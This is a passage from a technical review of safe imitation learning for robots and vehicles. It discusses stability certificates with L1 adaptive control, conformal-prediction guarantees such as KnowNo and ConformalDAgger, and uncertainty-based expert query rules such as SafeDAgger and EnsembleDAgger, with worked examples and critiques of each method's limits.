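The proof treats the learner's errors as pushes on a system that the expert controls. It assumes incremental input-to-state stability, meaning that the expert's runs from different starting points converge and bounded pushes cause only bounded deviations. If the learner's actions are close enough to the expert's throughout a tube around the expert's path, the learner's run stays in that tube. Matching derivatives lets the learner meet this condition using data from the path alone. The more robust the expert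 is to pushes, the fewer orders of derivatives the learner must match, and for some very robust experts plain cloning is enough.

TaSIL needs no interactive expert, but it needs the derivatives of the expert's policy. If the expert is a program, it may be able to calculate them. For other experts, Pfrommer and colleagues approximate them with finite differences, which compare the expert's actions in neighbouring states. A human driver would presumably have to demonstrate actions in those neighbouring states too.

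### Cancelling what the model leaves out

TaSIL deals with the shift the learner causes, but wind and errors in the model can still push the vehicle off course. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat and colleagues therefore add the adaptive controller from *L1-DRAC*. It runs the model alongside the real vehicle and compares the two at short intervals. If the model predicts an offset of 3 centimetres and the sensor measures 5, the controller treats the other 2 as the effect of something the model left out. A filter smooths out rapid changes in the estimated push, and the controller steers against the result. The controller is based on L1 adaptive control, which engineers have flown on a scale model of a transport aircraft at NASA and on a Learjet.

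The certificate is a number, ρ, that engineers can in principle calculate before the vehicle moves. At every moment, the average distance between the real vehicle and the expert's path in the model is at most

ρ = ρ(TaSIL) + ρ(L1).

The proof compares the expert and the real vehicle with an imaginary run in which the learner controls the undisturbed model. The first term limits the distance from the expert to this run, and the second limits the distance from this run to the real vehicle. With n demonstrations, the first term shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the second doesn't depend on n because the controller needs no training.

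The controller's part of the certificate can also be stated for distributions over states. At each time, the distribution of the real vehicle's state lies within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the model's. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is, roughly, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. The sets of distributions within the fixed distance form an "ambiguity tube", a reach-tube of distributions instead of states.

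If ρ is 10 centimetres, the certificate still allows up to a 10 per cent chance that the car is more than a metre off at a given moment. Gahlawat and colleagues give a sharper bound for the controller's part, but both bounds apply to one moment at a time, not to a whole drive.

In a simulated system with four state variables and 20 demonstrations, TaSIL worked as predicted when there were no disturbances. With disturbances, TaSIL alone let the system become unstable, while adding the adaptive controller kept the gap bounded. The system had a separate control input for each state variable, which makes disturbances unusually easy to cancel. A car on ice, by contrast, may have too little grip to steer against a push even if the controller estimates the push correctly.

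### The drone that leaves its expert's path

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, use a similar architecture but a different training objective. They train the learner to match the expert under the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the expert's path, and penalise it if its next state comes closer to a forbidden region than a margin proportional to ρ. With two boundaries, the margin is about 6.3ρ for an accepted risk of 5 per cent at each step, and about 14ρ for a risk of 1 per cent.

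Aboudonia and Hovakimyan compared four cases using a simulated drone with twelve state variables and a linear model of its motion. An expert planner flies the drone around a horizontal circle of radius 0.8, and the learner sees ten demonstrations. The safe region ends at 0.8 in both the x and y directions, so if the circle is centred on the origin, the expert's path just touches both boundaries.

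- Standard TaSIL without disturbances followed the circle.
- With disturbances, it deviated from the circle.
- With disturbances and the adaptive controller, it stayed closer to the circle.
- The robust and safe version, also with disturbances and the controller, followed the expert on the far side of the circle and turned inward near the boundaries.

Only the last version avoided the unsafe region. Even the undisturbed copy failed, because the expert had left it no margin.

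The drone had no certificate, however. Calculating ρ requires the learned policy, and training that policy requires ρ, so Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose ρ empirically. The safety condition was also only a penalty in training, so training could accept some violation of it in exchange for closer imitation. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) instead imposes probabilistic safety constraints while the system plans its next moves. It uses the adaptive controller's certificate to account for uncertainty about the system itself and a finite set of samples to account for uncertainty about its surroundings.

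### Whose assumptions can anyone check?

Gahlawat and colleagues object that most remedies for distribution shift, including DAgger, rest on "unverifiable assumptions", such as access to an interactive expert. The objection is partly fair. An engineer can easily check whether an expert is available, but it is much harder to verify that the expert will answer correctly and in time in an unforeseen situation, or that the learner's hypotheses include the expert's true policy.

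The dynamics model and the limit on disturbances are also assumptions. The certificate requires known limits on how fast the unmodelled forces can grow as the state changes. It also requires the expert's runs in the model to converge at a known rate from every possible state, a condition that fails for a real car that cannot return to its lane from a ditch. The learned model must be accurate on the demonstrations, and the combined bound holds relative to those demonstrations, not to the wider distribution they came from.

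Some of these assumptions are still easier to test than realizability. Engineers can measure forces in a wind tunnel, and if the wind exceeds its assumed limit during a drive, the car's measured position may differ from the predicted one by more than the model allows. A monitor could then call the expert. A learner may get no such warning when its list of hypotheses doesn't include the expert's policy.

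This advantage disappears if the sensor is wrong. Suppose a camera system places the lane's centre 30 centimetres too far to the right. The car then settles around the wrong line, and the whole 10-centimetre band moves with it, past a kerb 20 centimetres away. The adaptive controller can't detect the error, because the predicted and measured positions both contain it. Gahlawat and colleagues leave vision-based perception to future work.

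A certificate for the car's own motion also doesn't account for what other drivers will do unless someone models them. Some tasks have no usable model. In Cohen and colleagues' example of a sales representative, no equation describes how a client will react to an email, so an engineer can't compute a tube.

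## Statistical guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides coverage guarantees, which limit how often a set of predicted actions misses the expert's action. It needs neither an equation of motion nor a list of hypotheses about the expert, and it works with any learner, including an opaque neural network. An engineer compares the learner's predictions with the expert's actions in a sample of situations. The guarantee assumes that later situations resemble that sample.

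### Ten calibration scores

Suppose a trained policy predicts steering angles. An engineer picks ten situations from outside the training data, asks the expert for the right angle in each, and records how far off the policy was. In degrees, from smallest to largest, the errors are

0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0, 3.5.

These are the calibration scores. The method is called split conformal prediction because the engineer splits the calibration data off from the training data. To keep the miss rate at or below ε with N scores, the engineer takes the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting up from the smallest. For ε = 0.2 and N = 10, that is position 9, so the threshold is 2.0 degrees. In a new situation, the set contains every angle within 2.0 degrees of the prediction.

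If the policy's unknown error in the new situation is exchangeable with the other ten, meaning that every ordering of the eleven errors is equally likely, then the new error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The set misses the expert's angle only if the new error is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 2/11. Coverage is therefore 9/11, or about 82 per cent. This holds regardless of how good the policy is, although a poor policy makes larger errors and so gets wider sets.

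Ten scores are too few to guarantee 95 per cent coverage, because the formula gives position 11 and there is no eleventh score. The set would have to include every angle. That level of coverage requires at least 19 scores.

The 82 per cent is also an average over all the calibration samples the engineer might have drawn. If the ten errors happen to be unusually small, the threshold is too low for every later prediction. With ten errors, there is about a 15 per cent chance that the true coverage is below 70 per cent.

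Errors are exchangeable if the situations are independent draws from one distribution. In interactive imitation learning, the situations are neither independent nor drawn from one distribution. Consecutive camera frames are dependent because a car that is off course in one frame is usually still off course in the next. Retraining changes the distribution because the new policy visits different states.

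### The robot that asks which bowl

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that applies the method to robots that plan with a large language model. They believe they were the first to do this. In one of their examples, a person tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one.

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
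2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probabilities for the letters A to E serve as its confidence in the options. The probability of a whole sentence would be a poor measure, because it depends heavily on the sentence's length.
3. The program keeps every option whose confidence reaches the conformal threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a human picks the right option from the set, or stops the robot if the right one isn't there.

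Each calibration score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios and made the threshold stricter so that the guarantee holds with 99 per cent confidence for the sample they drew. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 15 per cent then requires calibrating for about 11 per cent. If the human always answers correctly, the robot ends up with the wrong plan, or none, only when the set leaves out the right option, so 85 per cent coverage gives a success rate of at least 85 per cent.

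In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one example and score it by the step at which the model was least confident in the right option. A threshold that keeps the right option at that step also keeps it at all the others. The 85 per cent coverage therefore applies to the whole task. If ten independent steps each had 85 per cent coverage, the right option would be kept at all ten only about 20 per cent of the time. The calibration tasks follow correct actions throughout, and the robot does too until the threshold first excludes the right option, so such a miss is equally likely in calibration and in use. Foster and colleagues rely on the same fact in their bound for behaviour cloning.

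### KnowNo in simulation and on robots

Ren and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm vague instructions for moving blocks and bowls, such as to move "a few blocks". They aimed for 85 per cent success and ran 200 trials for each method in each of three settings. KnowNo's success rates were closest to the target overall. A rival method, Simple Set, adds options in order of the model's raw confidence until their combined confidence reaches the target. At some success levels, KnowNo needed as much as 24 per cent less human help than Simple Set.

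Another competing method prompted the model 20 times with different examples and counted how often it gave each answer. In some scenarios, none of the 20 answers was correct, so the correct option had a confidence of zero and asking for more help no longer improved the result. The members of an ensemble can also all agree on a wrong answer.

Two further tests used physical robots. In the first, which ran for 50 trials, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. In the second, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen and had to interpret instructions like the one about the bowl.

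| Task and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, no help | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The plans met their targets, but in the kitchen the robot's task completion rate was 11 percentage points lower than its rate of correct plans. The guarantee doesn't cover this gap because it assumes that the robot can carry out its plan. It also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the scene completely, so the threshold can't correct for a metal bowl that the object detector misses.

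KnowNo often needed help, but Simple Set needed it in all of the sorting trials and 81 per cent of the kitchen trials. When Ren and colleagues tried the kitchen scenarios with GPT-3.5, without the robot, the model favoured options D and E regardless of content. Its plans were still right in 87 per cent of cases, but it needed help in 86 per cent. The guarantee still holds with a worse model but requires more questions, which is a reason to look for better confidence scores. *LBAP* (2024) treats KnowNo as a basic baseline and adds an estimate of whether an action is feasible.

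The success rate includes both trials in which a human helped and trials in which the robot acted alone. In the kitchen, the robot acted without asking for help in 33 per cent of trials. If the permitted misses, 15 per cent of all trials, all occurred when the robot acted alone, it would choose wrongly in about 45 per cent of the trials it handled alone. The reported figures don't show how the misses were divided between the two kinds of trial. A miss is much less dangerous when several options remain, because the human sees the set and can stop the robot.

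A guarantee strict enough for dangerous work would need far more data. To promise 99.9 per cent coverage with 99 per cent confidence, an engineer needs at least 4,603 calibration scenarios. Labelling them would take about 46 hours at the pace Ren and colleagues report for multi-step tasks, roughly four hours per 400 examples. With only 4,603 scenarios, the threshold has to be as low as the lowest confidence given to the correct option in any scenario, and the robot might then ask for help almost every time.

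### A threshold that moves

KnowNo sets its threshold once, so its guarantee can fail when the situations or the expert's habits change. Quantile tracking adjusts the threshold after every prediction instead. Let q(t) be the threshold at step t, α the target miss rate and γ the step size. Let err(t) be 1 if the set missed the expert's action and 0 if it didn't. Then

q(t+1) = q(t) + γ·(err(t) − α).

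With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and each hit lowers it by 0.005. The threshold stays level only if hits outnumber misses nine to one, which is the target rate.

This works even if an adversary picks the data. Suppose the scores lie between 0 and B = 1, the target miss rate is 10%, and γ = 0.05. When the threshold is above 1, the set covers everything and the threshold falls, and when it is below 0, every prediction misses and the threshold rises, so it stays within a range of width B + γ = 1.05. The threshold's total change is γ times the number of misses above the target, so that number can't exceed 1.05/0.05 = 21. There can be at most 31 misses in 100 steps instead of 10, and at most 1,021 in 10,000 steps instead of 1,000.

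The rule needs the expert's action at every step, which an interactive learner is supposed to avoid. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* therefore introduces intermittent quantile tracking, for the case where a label arrives at step t with a known probability p(t). If no label arrives, the threshold stays where it is. If one does,

q(t+1) = q(t) + (γ/p(t))·(err(t) − α).

With p = 0.2, the learner sees one label in five but moves the threshold five times as far, so the average movement is the same as before. The paper's bound on the difference between the actual miss rate and α is, for a constant step size,

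(B + γ/p)/(γT).

With B = 1, γ = 0.05 and p = 0.2, this is 25/T. Miscoverage may be off by 0.25 after 100 steps and by 0.0025 after 10,000. At five decisions a second, 100 steps take 20 seconds and 10,000 take about 33 minutes.

The proposition bounds only the expected miss rate, because the proof in the appendix averages over which steps happen to bring a label. The proposition's wording, however, suggests that the bound holds in every run. In *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading*, Hou, Park and colleagues (2025) use the same update to calibrate approximate solutions of linear equations, and they state the result as expected coverage.

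Single runs can exceed the bound. Suppose, for example, that every score is 1 and the threshold starts at 0. Each labelled miss raises the threshold by 0.225, so the sets cover nothing until the fifth label. That label arrives after 25 steps on average, but in about 14 per cent of runs it takes more than 35, so the learner exceeds the bound of 35 misses in the first 100 steps.

### ConformalDAgger

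ConformalDAgger bases its query rule on this threshold. For each coordinate of the action, such as the position of a robot's hand along one axis, it keeps a lower and an upper threshold and forms an interval around the learner's prediction. Because requiring a set with only one member is unrealistic for continuous actions, the learner measures its uncertainty by the overall size of the interval and queries the expert when that size exceeds a fixed limit. At the end of each episode, ConformalDAgger adds the expert's labels to the training data, as in DAgger, and retrains the policy on a buffer that drops the oldest examples.

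In the main simulation, a robot moved a cup to the expert's preferred place over 15 episodes. The simulated expert also intervened at random on 20 per cent of steps and changed its goal in the fifth episode.

- ConformalDAgger's interventions rose at once from about 20 to about 60 per cent of steps, while those of EnsembleDAgger, which asks when an ensemble of policies disagrees, stayed near 30 per cent.
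- ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2. EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 1.0 and settled at 0.4.
- ConformalDAgger's retrained policy followed the new goal sooner than EnsembleDAgger's or SafeDAgger's, and with fewer interventions than LazyDAgger needed.

A settled miss rate of 0.2 is twice the paper's target of 0.1 in other tests. The guarantee could hardly prevent this, because each episode lasted at most 100 steps and the thresholds restarted every time. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* acknowledges that real robot runs are finite and uses these experiments to support the method's practical value.

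When the expert's goal stayed the same but the robot started from a new position, ConformalDAgger did no better than EnsembleDAgger. A possible explanation is that ConformalDAgger's thresholds depend on recent errors and not on what the robot observes, so at any moment its interval has the same size in every situation. A new situation widens the interval only after the robot has made mistakes there and an expert has labelled some of them. A car with this query rule could reach its first snow-covered junction with a narrow interval and drive on without asking for help.

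The paper's appendix reports a different result for a robot arm that threads a nut onto a peg. In this task, ConformalDAgger queried the expert more often than the other methods and ended with a higher success rate, whether or not the peg had moved. Since the advantage appeared even without this shift, it probably came from the extra labels for a policy that was still poor.

The whiteboard trial tested the method on a physical arm with seven joints. A person first used a virtual-reality controller to demonstrate straight-line wiping 50 times. The policy took camera images and predicted 16 actions at a time, or about one second of movement. The person then worked with the robot for 25 runs before retraining, and the interface prompted for a correction with a probability of 20 per cent, regardless of what the robot was doing. When the person switched to a zig-zag, the robot's own requests led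 to about 35 time steps of human control, far more than when the person's wiping pattern stayed the same. After retraining, the policy wiped in a more distinct zig-zag than policies trained with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger.

The comparison of zig-zags was visual, and the trial doesn't measure safety. The robot also stopped while it waited for help. This is harmless for an arm with a sponge, but a car in traffic often can't stop.

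### Labels when the learner feels sure

The prompts at random moments are essential to the method. Suppose the learner asks for labels only when its interval is wide, and the expert changes the goal while the interval is narrow. No label arrives, so the threshold doesn't move, and the interval stays narrow while every prediction misses. In the formula, p is then zero and the bound is infinite. Hou and colleagues therefore require the probability of feedback to stay above some positive minimum at all times. With p = 0.01 and the other values as before, the bound is 120/T, which falls to 0.1 after 1,200 steps, compared with 250 for p = 0.2.

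In any given situation, the chance of receiving a label must also not depend on whether the learner is wrong. An interface that prompts at random can ensure this, but a person who decides when to intervene will not. If the learner's worst moments pass so quickly that the expert supplies a label half as often after a miss as otherwise, the upward and downward movements of the threshold balance at a miss rate of about 18 per cent instead of 10. A supervisor who steps in mostly after mistakes instead makes the intervals wider than necessary.

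*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that either predicts or queries at each step, so it never finds out whether any of its own predictions was right. A robot that works alone unless it calls someone is in a similar position. The algorithm queries at random with a small fixed probability. It uses each answer to check how every candidate threshold would have done at that step, then favours those that would have produced a small prediction set containing the answer.

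The algorithm queries the human on a fraction T^(−1/3) of its T steps, and its expected coverage falls short of a chosen level β by an amount of the same order. For a million steps and 100 candidate thresholds, Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies about 10,000 queries and a shortfall of at most about 5 percentage points. They count every query as a miss, so the human's answers can't improve the learner's coverage.

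They also prove that a query rate that adapts to the situation can't improve on a fixed random rate in the worst case. An adaptive rate may still help if the data have structure to exploit, and every uncertainty-aware learner is designed for that case. The theorem assumes that the sequence of situations is chosen before the run begins, but a car's next situation depends on how the learner steers, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to driving.

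### Asking about states far from the data

*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) uses the same kind of threshold to reduce the number of labels the expert must provide. Its method, CRSAIL, measures how far a state is from the expert-labelled states, usually by the distance to the fifth nearest. The initial policy runs for some episodes, and the threshold is set to a quantile of the distances for the states it visits. After each later episode, the expert labels only the states whose distance exceeds the threshold.

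The expert doesn't have to be present during the episode, but the learner then acts alone throughout and nobody prevents its accidents. CRSAIL reduces the number of labels needed but is not designed to keep training safe.

In three simulated tasks, the experts were trained programs. For each task, the table compares the total number of queries with DAgger's total, where the expert labels every state, and with the lower of the EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger totals.

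| Task | Share of DAgger's queries | Share of the better rival's queries |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 3% | 35% |
| Pushing an object with an arm | 28% | 52% |
| Hopping on one leg | 37% | 133% |

On the first two tasks, CRSAIL reached at least 95 per cent of the expert's reward in every run. On hopping, it needed a third more labels than ThriftyDAgger but reached that level in 24 of 25 runs, compared with ThriftyDAgger's 22. The hopping expert itself usually fell after a few hops, so its data contained failures, and closeness to such data is a weaker sign that the learner knows what to do.

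Conformal prediction provides only a weak guarantee in this method. In these tests α was 0.93 or 0.95, so roughly 93 or 95 per cent of the initial policy's states counted as unfamiliar at the start. With α = 0.93, the coverage formula would guarantee only that at least 7 per cent of states need no label. Queries fell later, as labelled states filled the space around the learner's path while the threshold stayed fixed. Firouzkouhi and colleagues found that recalibrating with each new policy largely removed this decline. They also call the coverage formula an idealised reference rather than a strict guarantee, because successive states are correlated and the policy keeps changing.

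### Misses that come together

Coverage is an average, so if junctions make up 5 per cent of a drive, a learner's prediction sets can omit the expert's action at every junction and still have 95 per cent coverage. A rule that ignores the road can achieve 90 per cent by listing every action on nine of every ten steps and no actions on the tenth.

Misses also cluster in ordinary data. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* tested intermittent quantile tracking on Amazon's share price, with the true price visible on a tenth of the steps. With one forecasting model, coverage was 89.9 per cent, almost exactly the target, yet the longest run of misses averaged 27 steps. If misses were independent, a test of a few thousand steps would rarely contain more than four in a row. Share prices differ from driving, but at five decisions a second, 27 steps would last more than five seconds on the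 road.

Coverage also doesn't measure harm. An interval that misses the expert's steering angle by a tenth of a degree counts the same as one that misses it by 30 degrees. An interval can also cover the expert's action when the learner's action is dangerous. If a driver sometimes passes the pillar in the car park on the left and sometimes on the right, and the learner predicts the middle, an interval around straight ahead may contain both of the driver's choices. It would then cover the expert's action every time, even though the learner steers the car into the pillar.

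### Why no method covers every situation

A guarantee for each situation would solve the problem of clustering, but no method can provide a useful one without assumptions about the distribution. Such a method would have to guarantee, say, 90 per cent coverage in every situation, under any distribution, from a finite sample. But when a junction is described by continuous measurements, exactly the same description almost never recurs.

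1. Draw a region around this junction so small that the sample almost certainly contains nothing from it.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical except that, inside the region, the expert always takes some other action, y.
3. The sample looks the same in both worlds, so the method produces the same set for the junction.
4. The promise also applies in the second world, so the set must contain y with a probability of about 90 per cent.

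Since y could have been any action, the set must contain each possible action with that probability. The set is therefore nearly useless for choosing an action, and a learner that asks the expert for help whenever several actions remain would ask almost all the time. Guarantees are still possible for specific groups, such as junctions or snow, but an engineer must think of each group in advance, collect examples from it and calibrate on it separately. Nine scores from each group are enough for 90 per cent coverage on average.

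High overall coverage limits the miss rate in any large group, even one that nobody has named. If the overall miss rate is at most 0.1 per cent, any group that makes up at least 1 per cent of situations has a miss rate of at most 10 per cent. This requires at least 999 calibration scores and usually much larger prediction sets, and it gives no protection at a junction that accounts for one situation in 10,000.

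### Recognising what is unfamiliar

Engineers might instead add a detector for unfamiliar situations and call the expert whenever it flags one. Conformal prediction can calibrate any measure of novelty, and *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* notes that roboticists have already used it for early warning systems. If the calibration scores come from ordinary driving, the threshold guarantees that at most, say, 5 per cent of ordinary situations trigger a false alarm. There is no guarantee on how many unfamiliar situations the detector will catch, because the calibration sample contains none.

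More ordinary data can't close this gap without an assumption about how unfamiliar situations differ from familiar ones. New ordinary situations will fall between the points of any finite sample, so a useful detector has to accept most of the space between those points. Some unfamiliar danger may fall there too. If that danger also produces the same camera image as an ordinary scene, as black ice and wet asphalt can, a detector that uses only the image must accept both or reject both.

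Examples of known dangers help with those dangers and similar ones. An engineer can also add a sensor that distinguishes the two cases, such as a thermometer for the road surface. Both remedies require knowing something about the danger beforehand. Plaut and colleagues' learner also needs such knowledge to measure distances between situations in a way that reflects risk.

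## Simulation experiments on when to ask

Engineers can also adopt a query rule that has no guarantee and test it in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Most such rules compare a number with a threshold set by hand. The number is usually the learner's disagreement with the expert or the spread among several predictions. Neither measures danger directly, so a rule protects the vehicle only if the number is high in the states where the learner could do harm.

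Chernova and Veloso's Confident Execution was one of the earliest rules for when a robot should ask for help, according to Diaz Cabrera. The robot asks its teacher when its confidence falls below a threshold. Chernova and Veloso later found that one threshold wasn't enough for more complex classifiers, so they gave each boundary between actions its own. Most of the neural network rules that followed again used the same one or two thresholds in every situation.

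### Predicting disagreement with the expert

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, added a second network to DAgger and called the result SafeDAgger. Let L(s) be the learner's steering command in state s and E(s) the expert's. The second network is a classifier that predicts whether

‖L(s) − E(s)‖² > τ.

If the classifier predicts yes, the expert drives, and otherwise the learner does. The classifier needs the expert's commands while it trains but not while the car is driving. After each round, the expert's commands in the flagged states join the dataset, and both networks train again.

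Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in the racing simulator TORCS, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a program that knew the exact position and speed of the cars, while the learner saw only a camera image. Steering commands ranged from −1 to 1. With τ set to 0.0025, a steering difference of more than 0.05, or 2.5 per cent of the full range, counted as unsafe. At the start, about 22 per cent of the training examples exceeded this threshold.

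A cloned policy drove poorly by itself. With the classifier deciding when to call the expert, the policy completed the test tracks without trouble, and the expert drove 7 per cent of the time on empty tracks and 11 per cent in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner also drove without failures when it had no expert to call. DAgger improved more slowly. Both methods trained on 70,000 new examples over the three rounds, but DAgger's were selected at random from a much larger collection. The comparison suggests that the learner gains more from labels on states the classifier flagged than from labels on random ones.

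Zhang and Cho argue that the classifier's task is easier than the driver's, since it may only need to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one. But the classifier uses the learner's own internal features, so it can't distinguish black ice from wet asphalt if those features don't. The measure of disagreement also omits braking, so a learner that steers exactly as the expert does towards a stationary car but doesn't brake has a disagreement of zero and counts as safe.

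### Measuring the spread of predictions

The same threshold can be too strict on a wide road and too lenient beside a wall. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, raised this objection to SafeDAgger and proposed to allow less disagreement where the learner is uncertain. They estimate uncertainty with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. Running the network N times with different units switched off gives N candidate actions. The learner acts if

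(number of candidates within τ of the expert's action) / N ≥ p.

It then takes the average of the candidates. Suppose the expert steers 10 degrees, τ is 2 degrees and p is 0.6. Candidates of 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 11 degrees all pass, so the learner drives. Candidates of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 degrees have the same average, but only one of the five is close enough, so the expert drives. The handover makes no difference at that step because the average matches the expert's action, but it matters when the average is wrong by an amount that a plain threshold would tolerate.

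Menda and colleagues tested the rule on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for distance. They called a method safe if the learner and expert together earned as much reward during training as the expert did alone. DropoutDAgger met this standard, but DAgger did not, and neither did an idealised SafeDAgger that sees the expert's true action instead of predicting it. Adding noise to the learner's observations did not change the result. In another test, a car had to leave a room through a 20-metre exit, using noisy distance measurements. Every DropoutDAgger setting they tried kept the joint reward high, but with the strictest settings the learner did no better than a clone.

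Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, replaced dropout with an ensemble, a group of separate networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data. Let ā be the average of their actions and σ² the variance. The learner acts only if

‖ā − E(s)‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ.

The first condition is called the discrepancy rule and the second the doubt rule. The doubt rule assumes that a careful expert keeps away from danger, so the states it rarely visits are more likely to be dangerous. The networks should disagree in those states because they have few examples of them.

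Menda and colleagues tested this assumption by having the learner stabilise a simulated pendulum. The expert's limited force can stabilise it only from some states, and leaving those states counted as a failure. This set of states is close to Diaz Cabrera's recoverability region, so the experiment tests whether unfamiliar states are also the ones from which the expert can't recover, which his definitions left open. With the doubt rule alone, the learner had no failures in 30 repetitions of six training rounds. With the discrepancy rule alone, it failed at both thresholds they tried, and the stricter threshold reduced failures but also impaired learning. The doubt rule let the learner act only near states that the expert had labelled, whereas the discrepancy rule also let it act wherever its guess happened to match the expert's, often in dangerous places.

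Menda and colleagues ran each setting 100 times on the half-cheetah. For a given loss of joint reward during training, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule. Using both rules raised the joint reward further but improved the learner itself only slightly, and at only one of five settings. As they point out, this task has no strict notion of safety, since a fall only reduces the runner's reward.

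They also acknowledge that the method treats familiar situations as safe, and that some tasks force an expert to travel close to danger. For example, a driver who takes the same mountain road every day, half a metre from the drop, produces thousands of examples there. The networks' predictions will agree closely, even though a small mistake there is fatal, and the doubt rule alone would let the learner's action differ from the expert's by any amount. The method also assumes that the expert usually has one preferred action. If the recordings show drivers passing a pillar on both sides, networks trained to minimise squared error may all predict a path down the middle, into the pillar, with little disagreement.

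### Fewer handovers

A classifier whose output hovers around its threshold can pass control back and forth many times in a minute. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, include these handovers in the expert's burden:

B = L·C + D.

The expert's burden is CL + D, where C is the number of handovers, D is the number of actions the expert takes, and L is the time a handover takes, measured in actions. If the expert takes over ten times for two actions each, there are 20 handovers, counting each return of control, and the burden is 20L + 20. If the expert takes over twice for ten actions each, the burden is 4L + 20. With L = 10, the burdens are 220 and 60, although the expert takes 20 actions in both cases.

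LazyDAgger calls the expert in the same way as SafeDAgger. Once the expert is in control, the system can compare the expert's actual action with the one the learner would have taken. It returns control to the learner only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two thresholds helps avoid constant switching.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger performed as well as DAgger with 88 per cent fewer expert actions, and it needed 60 per cent fewer handovers than SafeDAgger. These figures are averages over the tasks, each run with only three random seeds. In the later tests of TubeDAgger, LazyDAgger had more handovers than EnsembleDAgger on all four tasks. In a simulation of smoothing fabric, LazyDAgger needed fewer handovers than SafeDAgger but more expert actions, which reduces the total burden only if L, the burden of a handover relative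 to an action, is high enough. If avoiding 20 handovers takes 100 extra actions, for example, L must be above 5.

LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the expert's actions so that the learner encounters more of the surrounding states. This seems to help learning, but it disturbs the expert in the states where the learner called for help. Hoque and colleagues assume that the task can pause while control switches between the learner and the expert, which is often impossible for a car in traffic.

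The four rules also differ in how much work they leave for the expert.

| Rule | Condition for the learner to act | Expert's action needed at every step? |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Predicted disagreement is small | No |
| DropoutDAgger | Enough candidates are close to the expert's action | Yes |
| EnsembleDAgger | Spread and actual disagreement are both small | Yes |
| LazyDAgger | Predicted disagreement is small or, after a handover, actual disagreement is very small | No |

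DropoutDAgger and EnsembleDAgger reduce the time the expert spends in control, but not the number of labels the expert provides. Menda and colleagues suggest that EnsembleDAgger can save queries, because the expert's action is needed for comparison only when the doubt rule is satisfied. But when the rule isn't satisfied, the expert has to act anyway. During training, both methods filter out the learner's bad actions before they reach the vehicle. After deployment, a learner without an expert can't check its disagreement with one and can use only the spread.

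### A compromise between learner and expert

Handovers can be abrupt even when they are rare. If the learner steers 5 degrees left and the expert steers 5 degrees right, the command jumps by 10 degrees in a single step, which could make a running robot fall. *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) modifies EnsembleDAgger to avoid such jumps.

- **Controlled spread.** During training, a penalty keeps each network's action within a chosen distance of the expert's, without letting all of them match it exactly. An engineer can then set the doubt threshold with some idea of how large the spread will be.
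- **Consensus.** The robot carries out a weighted compromise between the expert's action and those of the ten networks. Depending on how the candidates are distributed, it lies nearer their median, their mean or the midpoint of their range.
- **Coloured noise.** The learner's actions include noise that drifts slowly instead of changing at every step, which takes the robot into new states without shaking it.

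Kobayashi compared CubeDAgger with EnsembleDAgger on three simulated robots, using 21 random seeds for each condition. The expert, a trained program, again supplied an action at every step. With thresholds close to the recommended ones, EnsembleDAgger let the learner make large errors, and the score fell sharply during training. When the limit on disagreement was ten times lower, the expert was in control most of the time, and the learner's experience was too limited to make it robust. CubeDAgger kept the score higher than EnsembleDAgger did with the looser thresholds, and its policies coped better with random disturbances after training.

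Combining the expert's action with the networks' also carries a risk that these tasks may not reveal. If the expert swerves left around the pillar while the networks steer right, an action between the two sends the robot towards the pillar. The weights reduce this risk by favouring the expert when its action is far from the networks', but while the networks keep some weight, the robot generally doesn't carry out the expert's emergency command in full. The penalty that controls the networks' spread applies only to states in the training data, so it can't determine how much they will disagree in a state that no expert has labelled.

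### Diaz Cabrera's mixing rule

Diaz Cabrera also mixes the learner and the expert, but by chance. His algorithm, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Mixing and Sampling (UPMS), gives each of them a weight that falls as its uncertainty U rises:

α(U) = 1 − tanh(U).

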